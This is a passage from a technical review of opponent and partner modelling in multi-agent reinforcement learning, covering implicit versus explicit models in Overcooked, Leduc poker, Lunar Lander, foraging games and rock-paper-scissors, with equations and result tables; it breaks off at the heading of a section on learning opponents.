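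The Overcooked experiments have other limits. They used only one game, and the researchers kept the best of five training runs for each agent and kitchen. The unfamiliar partners used the same underlying networks as the training partners and differed only in speed, and two of the five test cooldowns also appeared in training. None of the agents had an explicit model, so the results show that an implicit model can be enough to adapt, but not whether it adapts as well as an explicit one would.

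### StratFormer: a mixed case

Poker offers a competitive comparison. StratFormer, the Leduc hold'em agent that Caen and colleagues trained, adapts during a match without changing its weights. It is a transformer, a network that looks back over the recorded history instead of compressing it into a single running state, and its history can cover about 375 hands. One output gives the probabilities of folding, calling and raising. A second output predicts what the opponent will do. Training minimises

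$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{opp}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{opp}}$ is the error in predicting the opponent's actions and $\alpha$ sets how much that error counts. The policy's own error has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(\pi_{\text{eq}}, \pi) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(a_{\text{BR}}, \pi)$$

CE stands for cross-entropy, which measures how badly the network's probabilities $\pi$ fit a target. The first target is equilibrium play, $\pi_{\text{eq}}$, and the second is the best response to the current opponent, $a_{\text{BR}}$.

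Training has two phases. In the first, the agent plays the equilibrium strategy and concentrates on learning to predict, with $\alpha = 2$. In the second, $\alpha$ drops to 0.5 and the policy moves towards exploitation, at a rate that depends on the opponent's exploitability $\varepsilon$:

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0.35 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right)$$

The network trains only on best responses against opponents whose exploitability is at least 0.40 big blinds per hand. Against the least exploitable opponent in the test set, at 0.15, equilibrium play gets a weight of 0.22.

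StratFormer's worst result was against a player that called slightly too often, where it earned 0.171 big blinds per hand less than equilibrium play would have. Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer bluffed too much against an opponent that rarely folds. They conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough, because the policy also has to turn the prediction into a good counterstrategy.

They describe the adaptation as implicit in the network's attention to past behaviour, but StratFormer is not wholly implicit. Its second output is a readable prediction of the opponent's action. The policy doesn't take that prediction as input, but the two share most of the network, so learning to predict also shapes what the policy has to work with. When Caen and colleagues cut $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.2 in the second phase, the average gain over equilibrium play fell from 0.106 to 0.061, and the result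 against an equilibrium player went from −0.050 to −0.283. (They tested this version on fewer hands, so these numbers are rougher.)

The policy also receives a running record of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation. This tally is hand-built, much like the one in rock-paper-scissors, so the network doesn't have to learn that such counts are useful. A separate program also calculated the best response to each training opponent, so the network didn't learn from winnings alone. Lanctot and colleagues' recurrent agents are therefore better evidence for a purely implicit model in a competitive game.

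StratFormer's test opponents also resembled its training opponents. Caen and colleagues used new opponents for the test, but made both sets by shifting the equilibrium strategy's probabilities in a chosen direction, such as towards raising.

### Partners from another source

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) tested the effect of also changing the method. In its version of Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, and neither can land alone. The agent under test always controlled the main engine, and every agent had recurrent memory.

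Four groups of agents each trained with a different kind of partner. In population-based training, each agent learned with 45 others whose policies stayed fixed. In fictitious co-play, a 2021 method, the 45 partners were saved copies of 15 learners at three stages of skill. Agents in the third group each learned together with a single partner, taking turns to update. The fourth group trained with 45 "cognitively constrained" partners, which had human-like limitations. These partners reacted after a delay of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds, needed a pause before starting another input, and detected changes in speed or tilt only above a certain size. The exact limits varied by partner.

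Simmons and colleagues trained ten agents per method and tested them with new partners of all four kinds, over 96,000 episodes in total. For comparison, an unconstrained agent flying alone with all the thrusters scored about 286.

| Agent trained with | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 | +23.1 to +125.3 |
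| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 | −58.3 to −15.8 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 | −70.7 to −28.9 |
| One co-learning partner | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 | −51.1 to +5.5 |

Agents trained on a population did worse when their partners came from a different procedure, while agents trained with constrained partners did better. But constrained partners are the hardest for every agent to fly with, which skews the comparison. Agents trained with constrained partners have those partners as their baseline, so their change in score is pushed up. The other three groups face constrained partners as part of the test with new partners, so their changes are pushed down.

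By a rough calculation from the published averages, the population-based agents would have averaged about 268 with partners from other procedures if the constrained partners were excluded, a drop of 10 points instead of 35. For fictitious co-play, the drop would be about 22 points instead of 48. So these agents seem to depend somewhat on how their partners were made, but more than half of each published drop comes from the difficulty of the constrained partners.

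When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on the same partners, excluding any kind of partner that either agent had trained with, the advantage of constrained training disappeared. Agents with constrained training scored 4.5 points less than the population-based agents and 4.0 more than the fictitious co-play agents, and neither difference was statistically significant. They did beat the co-learning agents by 27.5 points, but the co-learning agents had started from scratch, while the others had first learned to fly alone.

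The case for constrained partners depends on whether they prepare an agent to play with people. In a pilot with 20 people, the constrained partners' solo play was closer to human play than that of unconstrained agents, but it still differed from people's play much more than people differed from one another. The constrained partners held down the side thrusters for an average of 280 milliseconds at a time, compared with 298 for people and 47 for unconstrained agents. As of October 2026, the planned study of 100 people flying with the trained agents had not taken place.

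### Varying the environment as well

Designers can also vary the training environment. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by plain self-play, but in a new randomly generated Overcooked kitchen each episode. These agents had never seen the five standard kitchens, yet they cooperated with unfamiliar partners there better than agents that had trained in those kitchens, including agents that had trained with a population of partners. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained by fictitious co-play, a population-based method, scored zero.

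A model of the partner may have little to do with this apparent adaptation, which arose without varied partners. An agent that trains in one kitchen can memorise a routine that works with one partner, but if the kitchen changes each time, it has to learn something more general, such as keeping out of the other cook's way. Jha and colleagues found that their agents collided with people less often than the other agents did. In terms of the cross-play experiments, varied kitchens probably reduce the trouble caused by unfamiliar situations and arbitrary conventions, so the agent has less to infer about its partner.

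A general habit doesn't help when the partners have to make the same arbitrary choice. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a foraging task in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with varied goal positions handled new positions well with a familiar partner. When the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the paper's method, which varies both partners and goal positions.

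That method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains several agents by self-play across many environments and saves each at an early, middle and late stage. It then trains a recurrent agent with these fixed partners, again across many environments. Jha and colleagues had tried to combine varied partners and varied environments with standard networks and got poor results. The new method adds a training objective in which the agent predicts the next state from its memory and its own action. Since the next state depends partly on what the partner does, the agent can predict it well only if its memory holds some information about the partner.

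These agents did best with people in Overcooked. They also outperformed the alternatives when paired with other agents, even in the standard kitchens, where several of the alternatives had trained and these agents had not. Their training partners were only about as varied as those in fictitious co-play, scoring 0.30 against 0.31 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, averaged over the standard kitchens. The method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* produced the most varied partners, which scored 0.43, but agents trained with them did worse, so more variety among partners evidently does not guarantee better cooperation.

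A classifier could predict the partner's stage of training from the agent's memory, and its accuracy rose during the episode. In identical situations, the agent acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one example, it held an onion near two unfinished soups. With a well-trained partner, it used the nearer pot, which needed two more onions, apparently relying on the partner to bring the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to go to the other pot, where its own onion would complete the soup.

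Like StratFormer, this agent has a partly explicit model of its partner. It predicts the next state, including the partner's position, so a person can read the partner's expected move from the prediction. These predictions were more accurate than chance, including for human partners. The policy acts on the memory rather than the prediction, but removing the prediction objective clearly lowered cross-play scores.

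### The conditions for adaptation

The matching game shows why memory and varied partners aren't enough alone. Without memory, no policy can average more than 0.5 across the two types of partner. With memory but only left-leaning partners in training, always playing left earns 0.9 and watching the partner doesn't improve on that, so the agent may never learn to watch. If the agent's reward were the same whichever side its partner chose, the agent would have no reason to tell partners apart, even if it trained with every kind.

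An implicit model therefore needs memory, varied training partners, and a reward that depends on telling those partners apart. Mon-Williams and colleagues' three comparison agents each lacked one of these, and their results fit this account. However, the evidence for the reward condition comes from probes and has another possible explanation. Even when all three conditions hold, the agent can be expected to adapt only to partners that resemble its training partners in the ways that matter for the task.

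This is enough to reject the claim that an agent facing external players always needs an explicit model, but it doesn't show that explicit prediction is useless. StratFormer and Cross-Environment Co-Play both learned to predict as part of their training, and weakening or removing that objective made both perform worse, even though neither policy takes the predictions as input.

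## How do explicit opponent models work, and when do they help?

Adding an explicit opponent model to an agent with memory and varied training partners may give the agent something that reward alone doesn't, such as faster learning or the use of data that the reward doesn't reflect. Whether it does depends largely on what the model predicts.

### What a model can predict

Albrecht and Stone group modelling methods mainly by what they predict about the opponent, such as its next action, type or goal. Deep learning has added methods that learn to summarise an opponent as a short vector, from which a second network can recover facts about that opponent.

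| Prediction | Example | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Rock 70%, paper 20%, scissors 10% | Choose the reply with the highest expected reward |
| Type | 88% likely to be an aggressive driver | Weigh plans by type, or pick a prepared strategy |
| Goal | Heading for the food in the far corner | Get there first, or go elsewhere |
| Learned summary | A vector of a few dozen numbers | Give it to the policy network as extra input |

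A model that learns to predict actions from scratch may need many observations before it is useful. Identifying an opponent's type is quicker, because the agent only has to work out which of several ready-made policies fits, but someone has to supply those policies. An opponent's goal explains many of its moves but often doesn't determine the next one, since an opponent heading for food may go around an obstacle on either side.

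### Updating beliefs about types

An agent that reasons about types starts with a prior probability $P(\theta)$ for each type $\theta$ on its list. After each move by the opponent, it raises the probability of the types that made the move likely and lowers the rest. After $t$ moves, its belief is

$$P(\theta \mid H_t) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi_\theta(a_\tau \mid H_\tau)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi_{\theta'}(a_\tau \mid H_\tau)},$$

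where $H_\tau$ is the history before move $\tau$ and $\pi_\theta(a_\tau \mid H_\tau)$ is the probability that type $\theta$ would have made the move the opponent actually made. The agent then chooses the action with the best expected return, averaged over the types in proportion to its belief.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analysed when an agent can learn to predict an opponent using a list of possible types. If the opponent keeps to one type, and that type is on the list with a prior above zero, the agent's predictions eventually become as accurate as if it knew the type. In experiments on 78 small two-player games, an agent with a list of ten types, including the true one, often found the true type within three to five rounds and usually within 20. Planning takes the most computation, because the amount needed grows exponentially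 with how far ahead the agent looks.

An agent can predict an opponent's actions well without identifying its type. Suppose two types both punish a betrayal by refusing to cooperate ever again, but one starts punishing with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once the punishment has begun, the agent can't learn any more about which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, because both types now behave identically.

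The guarantee disappears if the opponent's true type is not on the agent's list. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors considers two types. One throws rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. The other throws paper 80% of the time and rock and scissors 10% each. The actual opponent always throws scissors. Both types give scissors a probability of 0.1, so a belief that starts at 50:50 stays there however long they play. Averaging the two types, the agent expects rock 45% of the time, paper 45% and scissors 10%. Its best reply is paper, which loses to scissors every round.

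A poor fit shows up in the raw probabilities but not in the belief, because the update compares the types only with one another. After ten rounds, the observed throws have a probability of one in ten billion under each type, whereas a typical run from a real rock-lover (eight rocks and two other throws) has a probability of about one in 600. Albrecht and colleagues developed a statistical test, which can be run during play, to check whether a type explains the behaviour the agent has seen.

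They also suggest adding a learning model to the list. In the example, a third type could count how often the opponent has made each throw so far, add one to every count, and predict each throw in proportion to its count. The agent starts with equal belief in all three types, loses the first round, then puts 62.5% of its belief on the learning type and throws rock from then on.

A list that lacks the opponent's true type isn't always harmful. In another of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, an opponent alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent has to match it once. Suppose the list contains a type that always goes right and a type that repeats left, right, right. Neither is the true type, but both correctly predict that the opponent will go right on the second move, so the agent succeeds by then. If the only type on the list alternates starting with right, the agent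 never matches the opponent. Albrecht and Stone describe an agent in a grid-world pursuit game that played well without the true types on its list, because the list included sufficiently similar ones.

### A separate network for the opponent

Three designs from 2016 to 2020 brought opponent modelling into deep reinforcement learning, and researchers still use the last of them as a baseline. The earliest, in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds an opponent network to a Q-network, which estimates the value of each action from the current state. The opponent network's input is a set of hand-chosen statistics about the opponent's past play. In a soccer game on a small grid, these included how often the opponent had approached or avoided the agent and how often it had taken the ball.

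One version joins the opponent network's output to the Q-network's representation of the state. The other has several "expert" networks, each with its own estimate $Q_i$, and combines them:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on the statistics about the opponent, so different experts can specialise in different kinds of opponent. Both versions learn from reward alone, so the basic model is implicit. A designer can make it explicit by also training the opponent network to predict the opponent's action or type.

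The soccer opponent attacked in some games and only defended in others. Against the attacking version, a plain Q-network averaged 0.811, the two opponent networks averaged 0.870 and 0.875, and a specialist trained only against attackers averaged 0.897. Against the defensive version, all of them scored about the same. The plain network apparently didn't receive the statistics about past play, so some of the opponent networks' gain may come simply from having those statistics.

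The test of explicit prediction used quiz bowl, a trivia contest in which players can buzz in to answer before the question is finished. The agent played against recorded human players and had to decide when to buzz.

| Average reward in quiz bowl | Reward only | Also predicts when the opponent buzzes | Also predicts the opponent's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined networks | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
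| Mixture of experts | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Plain Q-network | 0.95 | | |

Explicit prediction helped the joined networks, whose training did not otherwise push them to tell opponents apart. The experts already separated opponents by how best to play against them, and adding buzz-time prediction made their performance worse. The paper's explanation is that the extra labels may not match the distinctions that matter for reward.

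### Inferring a goal from one's own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided a separate model altogether. Their agent's policy network takes in the state, the agent's own goal $z$ and a guess $\tilde z$ at the other player's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the guess to make the move it has just seen more likely:

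$$\tilde z \leftarrow \tilde z + \eta\, \nabla_{\tilde z} \log \pi(a' \mid s', \tilde z, z)$$

Here $a'$ is the other player's move, $s'$ is the state from that player's position and $\eta$ is the step size. The agent makes ten such adjustments per move, without needing labels for the other player's goals. Its weights change only at the end of the episode, to increase reward. In effect, each possible goal is a type, and the agent's own policy supplies the probability of each move.

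In the coin game, two partners collect coins of three colours, and each is secretly assigned one colour. Their shared reward is

$$R = n_{\text{own}}^2 + n_{\text{partner}}^2 - n_{\text{neither}}^2,$$

where each $n$ is the number of coins of that colour that the pair has collected. An agent that doesn't know its partner's colour can't tell the second kind of coin from the third. Two comparison agents learned to predict the partner's next move with about 50% accuracy, yet they picked up as many penalised coins as coins of the partner's colour. The agent that inferred goals picked up clearly more of its partner's coins and earned more.

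The comparison agents predicted their partner's next move, but the choice of coin depends on the partner's colour and only indirectly on that move. This is a more useful explanation of their failure than implicit modelling, which Raileanu and colleagues blame because the agents never output a goal. The agents do output readable predictions of the next move.

In a competitive crafting game with scarce ingredients, the goal-inferring agent won about 75% to 80% of its games, and the agents it beat won 15% to 20%. Its lead was small in a third game, where one player must hold a door open for the other, partly because the agent took longer to infer the goal. Across the three games, it had inferred the right goal by the end of roughly 60% to 80% of episodes.

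The method assumes that the other player would act as the agent would with the same goal. This was a fair assumption in these experiments because all the players had learned the same game in similar ways. Raileanu and colleagues left play with new agents to future work, so their results are little evidence of how the method would perform with external players. Its agents also took longer to train than the comparison agents.

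### Learning from data that is hidden during play

An agent often can't see what its opponent sees, or even what it does. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using that information in training only. Their method, called LIAM, has a recurrent encoder that turns the agent's own observations $o$ and actions $a$ into a summary $z_t$. From the summary, a decoder tries to reconstruct the opponent's current observation $o'_t$ and action $a'_t$. Training minimises

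$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[\lVert \hat o(z_t) - o'_t \rVert^2 - \log \hat p(a'_t \mid z_t)\right], \qquad z_t = f(o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}),$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode and $\hat o$ and $\hat p$ are the decoder's two outputs. The policy takes in the summary along with the current observation. After training, the designer removes the decoder, and the agent needs only its own observations and actions.

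One test game shows how much such a summary can hold. Two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they must tell each other by message. In one episode, the agent was red but at first inferred that it was blue and set off for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and watching its partner's reactions, and after about ten steps it turned round. By that stage of an episode, the decoder could recover the agent's own colour and the partner's action from the summary more than 90% of the time.

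Unlike the Overcooked experiments with recurrent agents, the LIAM experiments included a baseline without an opponent model, a recurrent policy trained for reward against the same ten opponent policies. LIAM earned more reward than this baseline in all three games, one cooperative, one competitive and one mixed. Its scores were closer to those of an agent that could see the opponent's observations and actions during play.

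So explicit prediction can help even when an agent already has memory and trains against varied opponents. But LIAM also had private information about its opponents during training, which the recurrent baseline didn't. In the colour game, Papoudakis and colleagues trained another version to predict the agent's own next observation and action instead. It scored lowest of all the versions tested, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the opponents' data. They also tested every agent against the ten policies it had trained with, so the results don't show how well the summary works for unfamiliar opponents.

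Another baseline predicted which of the ten policies the opponent was following. It did almost as well as LIAM in the colour game, where the policies used clearly different messages. It did worse in the other two, where it couldn't tell the policies apart.

### Letting the task decide what to predict

Each of these designs commits in advance to one kind of prediction. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no single choice suits every game. Their agent has four recurrent encoders that take in only its own observations and actions. One is trained to predict the opponents' next actions, another the opponents' current observations, a third a future state of the game, and the fourth the agent's own future rewards. Another network weighs the summaries these encoders produce and merges them into one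 for the policy. This network is trained together with the policy, so it can favour whichever summaries lead to more reward. As in LIAM, the decoders that turn summaries into predictions are used only in training.

The encoder for future rewards is trained to match each moment in a batch from past games with the total reward that followed it. It is only loosely an opponent model, because it predicts the agent's own rewards, but its output does contain information about the opponent. In three games, a simple classifier could identify the opponent more accurately from this output than from the output of an untrained network of the same design.

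The merged model matched or beat its competitors in most settings, including a football game with six opponents. Each of the four encoders did poorly in at least one game when used alone. The reward encoder had the most influence on the merged summary in two of the four games. In a simple form of poker, where the main problem is inferring a hidden card, the encoders for opponents' observations and future states mattered more.

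An opponent model trained to predict a badly chosen target can do worse than no opponent model. One competing method, which predicts a future state of the game, did well in a foraging game where everything was visible, but in one version of a predator-prey game with limited vision, it scored below an agent with no opponent model. That agent also had no memory, so these experiments don't show how much of the merged model's advantage an ordinary recurrent policy could have matched.

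### Choosing a specialist

A model can also select among whole policies. Ni and colleagues, whose signalling game showed a single policy settling into a compromise, built such a system for Overcooked. They first trained ten pairs of agents and measured how well the members of any two pairs, $A$ and $B$, could swap partners:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2) + J(B_1,B_2)}$$

$J$ is the expected return, so a value of 1 means that swapping does not reduce the return. They grouped similar pairs into clusters and trained one specialist policy to work with each cluster.

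The agent chooses a specialist during play by predicting what its partner intends to do next, out of 44 possible intentions such as picking up an onion from a particular pile. It uses a general predictor trained on all the partners and a separate predictor trained on each cluster. It starts with a random specialist, then switches to the one whose cluster predictor has most closely matched the general predictor on the play so far.

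With ten new partners, this method matched or beat a single policy trained with the whole pool in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks' view was limited. Having several networks gives the ensemble an advantage over a single policy, but its score fell when Ni and colleagues removed the selection step, so the choice of specialist evidently mattered. When they increased the pool from 5 partners to 75 in the kitchen they considered hardest, both methods improved, the ensemble more so.

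The system wasn't very sensitive to the list of intentions, since predicting the six basic moves instead of the 44 intentions lowered its average score only a little. But someone still has to write the list and label the training data, and if the list is too crude, the agent could treat different strategies as the same.

### Predicting where a rival is heading

Petran and Edelkamp studied when an opponent model helps. In their foraging games, the two agents see only two or five squares in each direction and nothing behind walls. The dense map has five pieces of food packed into the centre, and the sparse map has seven spread out behind walls. Both maps are symmetric, so evenly matched players should each collect half the food, which gives a game value of 2.5 pieces on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one.

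A transformer produces the heatmap of the rival's likely destinations from up to 50 past observations and the changes between them, which show, for example, where the rival moved out of sight. If the rival reached no more food before the episode ended, its final position served as the training label. Petran and Edelkamp blurred each label slightly so that training penalised near misses less than large errors.

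The learner trained against a greedy forager, which goes for the nearest food unless it believes the learner is closer. It was then tested against two other opponents, a forager that picks its targets at random and a tracker that sees the whole map and races to the food nearest the learner whenever it can get there first. The baseline was the same Q-network without the heatmap.

They also varied how the agents learned. One-step learning updates the value of a move from the next reward and an estimate of the rewards after it. Three-step learning uses the next three rewards, so finding food affects the values of earlier moves sooner. With three-step learning on the sparse map, the agent with the model collected 95% of the game value against the greedy forager at short range and 99.9% at long range. The baseline collected 77% and 88%.

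The table shows how many more pieces of food per game the agent with the opponent model collected than the baseline did on the sparse map. In the "blank" columns, the same trained agent played with its heatmap set to zero.

| Opponent | Vision | Three-step | Three-step, blank | One-step | One-step, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Greedy forager | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
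| Random-target forager | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Random-target forager | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

With three-step learning, the advantage also held against the random-target forager (+0.31 and +0.52). The policy had not trained against this opponent, but the opponent model's preliminary training had included games with the same kind of player. The result therefore shows that the policy can use heatmaps for a new opponent, but not that the model can predict an unfamiliar one. The smaller gain is also uncertain, because its standard deviation was also 0.31 and each setting had only three training runs.

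Against the tracker, the advantage all but vanished. A forager's destination is a fact about the map that the learner doesn't know. The tracker's destination depends on where the learner is going, and the learner knows that already. (Tracking is an expensive way to play. The tracker gave up about 2.2 pieces of food to deprive the learner of about one.)

### What the heatmap contributed

Blanking the heatmap separates the benefit of using predictions during play from the benefit to training. With three-step learning, both agents trained well, but the blanked agent did worse than the baseline in five of six cases, so the advantage came from using the predictions during play. Blanking hurt the agent more when its vision was short. Against the greedy forager, it lowered the agent's score by 1.10 pieces at short range and 0.48 at long range.

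With one-step learning, the blanked agent stayed ahead of the baseline in every case and kept about 40% to 100% of its advantage. The baseline had trained badly in these settings. At long range, all three of its runs ended at 37% to 46% of the game value. At short range, one run, which the table omits, collapsed completely. No run with the opponent model collapsed on either map. Much of the benefit here therefore came from steadier training, and it remained after the predictions were removed.

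Predicting the opponent may not be what made training more stable. The heatmap summarises a history of observations that the baseline never saw, and another summary of that history might have worked as well. A recurrent baseline would have tested this. Blanking the heatmap is also an imperfect test of how much the predictions help during play, because the agent had never trained with an empty heatmap and may have lost points only because the input was unfamiliar.

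The heatmap helped only because the model was trained before the policy. When Petran and Edelkamp trained both from scratch, the first heatmaps were little better than noise, so the Q-network learned to give them almost no weight and rarely went back to using them. They therefore trained the model first, on games between hand-written players, which requires such players or recordings of them.

### When a model is worth its cost

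Predicting a rival's behaviour helps little when losing a race to it does little harm. On the dense map, another piece of food is always close by, and wherever the baseline trained successfully, the model's advantage was at most 0.13 pieces against either forager. Similarly, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues found that the gaps between modelling methods generally widened as the opponents became more varied and therefore required more varied responses.

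Simpler information can sometimes replace an opponent model. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents on the sparse map a running estimate of where the food and the rival were, the model's average advantage against the greedy forager fell from 0.96 to 0.04 pieces at long viewing range, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 at short range. The model was therefore most useful when the agent's view was most limited. However, Papoudakis and colleagues warn that LIAM can learn only an average over the possible opponents if the opponent's actions never affect what the agent observes.

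How much harm a wrong prediction does depends on the decision it informs. In Zhou and colleagues' driving experiment, the agent lost about 590 points by mistakenly overtaking an aggressive-fast driver, but only about 61 by mistakenly staying behind a passive-slow one. If those were the only two types, the agent should overtake only when it is at least 91% sure that the driver is passive. A model that is right 80% of the time would be very useful in the matching game, but in this driving task, an agent that acted on the model's best guess would do worse than one that always stayed behind.

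The need for data about opponents may be the hardest limitation to avoid. LIAM and the four-encoder model learn from their opponents' private observations, which a designer can record for simulated players but not easily for people. An agent that uses its own policy to infer another player's goal needs no such data, but this method assumes that the two players are similar. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an explicit model may need a prohibitive number of examples before it produces anything useful. It argues that explicit models are better suited to games with hidden information, such as poker, where it is clear what the agent needs to predict.

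## What if the opponent switches or learns during play?

An opponent model goes out of date when the opponent changes its strategy. How quickly the agent recovers depends on what it assumes about how opponents change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use these assumptions to sort learning algorithms into five classes.

| Class | What the agent assumes | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The opponent never changes | Fictitious play, which counts all past moves equally | Its answer is wrong for a long time after a change |
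| Forget | Recent behaviour is the best guide | A tally that discounts old moves; Win or Learn Fast | Win or Learn Fast may not converge unless the opponent uses it too |
| Respond to target opponents | The opponent belongs to a known class | Minimax play; an agent that expects switches within a list of strategies | The opponent may use a strategy outside the class |
| Learn models | The opponent switches occasionally between strategies that the agent has to discover | Learn a model, detect a change, learn another, and keep the old one in case it is needed again | The opponent may be reasoning about the agent |
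| Theory of mind | The opponent is modelling the agent | Best response to the opponent's best response | The designer must supply the basic strategies, and the computation can be expensive |

The classes range from simple to sophisticated, but a more sophisticated agent doesn't always do better. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors expects the agent to throw rock, and so throws paper. An agent that works this out throws scissors and wins. But if the agent assumes the opponent reasons one step further, it expects the opponent to throw scissors, so it throws rock and loses to paper.

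### How much of the past to count

Suppose an opponent throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for 100 rounds, then changes to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). An agent that beats the most frequent throw should play paper before the switch and scissors after it, averaging 0.3 points a round each time. If it keeps playing paper after the switch, it loses an average of 0.1 points a round, so each round of delay lowers its expected score by 0.4 points.

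An agent that counts all past throws equally expects to have seen $50 + 0.2n$ rocks and $30 + 0.5n$ papers by $n$ rounds after the switch. It changes its answer when

$$30 + 0.5n > 50 + 0.2n,$$

which takes 67 rounds. The delay is always two thirds of the time before the switch, so an agent that has watched its opponent for longer takes longer to turn.

An agent that multiplies its old counts by 0.9 every round adapts much sooner. Throws from before the switch make up only about $0.9^n$ of its tally $n$ rounds after the switch. Paper overtakes rock when this share drops below 0.6, which takes 5 rounds.

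The shorter memory makes the tally noisier. With a discount of 0.9, the tally is about as reliable as a plain count of 19 rounds, and in a sample that small the opponent's favourite throw is often not the most frequent. The table gives approximate figures for three agents.

| Discount per round | Rounds to change the answer | Points lost to the delay | Wrong answers caused by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
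| None | 67 | 27 | 1% by round 100 |
| 0.97 | 17 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2 | 17% |

An agent loses 0.4 or 0.5 points for each wrong answer, so the agent with the 0.9 discount loses about 17 points to noise over 200 rounds. The delay raises its total loss to about 19 points, compared with about 10 for the agent with the 0.97 discount. If the opponent never switched, the plain count would do best. The right discount therefore depends on how often the opponent changes, information the agent rarely has. A recurrent network can learn a suitable rate if its training includes switches, as the training did for the Overcooked agents that recovered from a change of partner.

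Knowing the opponent's possible strategies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent knows the opponent uses one of these two strategies and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. After 100 typical rounds against the first strategy, it considers that strategy about five billion times more likely than the second. If the opponent then switches, the agent needs about 117 more rounds to favour the second strategy, even more than with the plain tally. If it allows for a 1% chance of a switch in each round, its belief never becomes so extreme, and it needs only about 14 rounds.

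### Detecting a switch

Another approach is to keep the same model until the opponent's behaviour no longer fits it. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a bank of possible opponent policies and a trained reply to each. When the opponent takes an action $a$, each policy's error is $1 - p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the probability it gave that action.

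Even the correct policy makes errors if the opponent acts partly at random, so a simple total would grow forever. The algorithm therefore subtracts an allowance $d$ at every step and keeps a running error $E$ for each policy:

$$E \leftarrow E + (1 - p(a)) - d, \qquad d = \alpha\, e_f + (1-\alpha)\, e_n$$

Here $e_f = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$ is the average error if the opponent is following the policy, and $e_n = (n-1)/n$ is the average error if the opponent picks among its $n$ actions with equal probability. The strictness $\alpha$ sets how close the allowance is to $e_f$. The algorithm keeps $E$ between zero and a threshold. When the error of the policy it currently assumes reaches the threshold, the agent adopts the policy with the lowest running error. It then halves that policy's error to avoid switching again too soon.

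In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent's original strategy has $e_f = 0.62$ and $e_n = 0.667$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the allowance is about 0.625, and the running error tends to fall by 0.005 a round before the switch. After the switch, the average error is 0.69, so the running error climbs by 0.065 a round and reaches a threshold of 1 in about 15 rounds. With $\alpha = 0.5$, detection takes about 21 rounds, but the running error tends to fall by 0.023 a round before the switch, so a few unusual throws are less likely to cause a false alarm.

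The method can't detect every change. If the opponent switched to throwing rock every time, the error would be only 0.5 a round, below the allowance. This does no harm here, because paper is still the right reply. A more serious case is a policy that gives all actions the same probability. Its error equals the allowance whatever the opponent does, so the method never detects a change. Mridul and colleagues leave opponents with such policies to future work.

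One test of the method used a 10-by-10 grid where two predators have to catch two prey at the same time. Predator B chased one prey for 100 steps and then the other, so predator A had to work out which one to chase. With switch detection, A averaged 90.0 points per episode. An agent trained by PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, averaged 60.1, although its training had included the same switches. The PPO agent usually did well but sometimes failed to complete the catch within the 40-step limit.

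This comparison favours switch detection because the bank contained only B's two policies, and the PPO agent chose its moves from the current state, with no memory of B's earlier moves. A comparison with a recurrent agent trained with the same switches would have been a fairer test of whether explicit detection helps.

### Preparing for an opponent that learns

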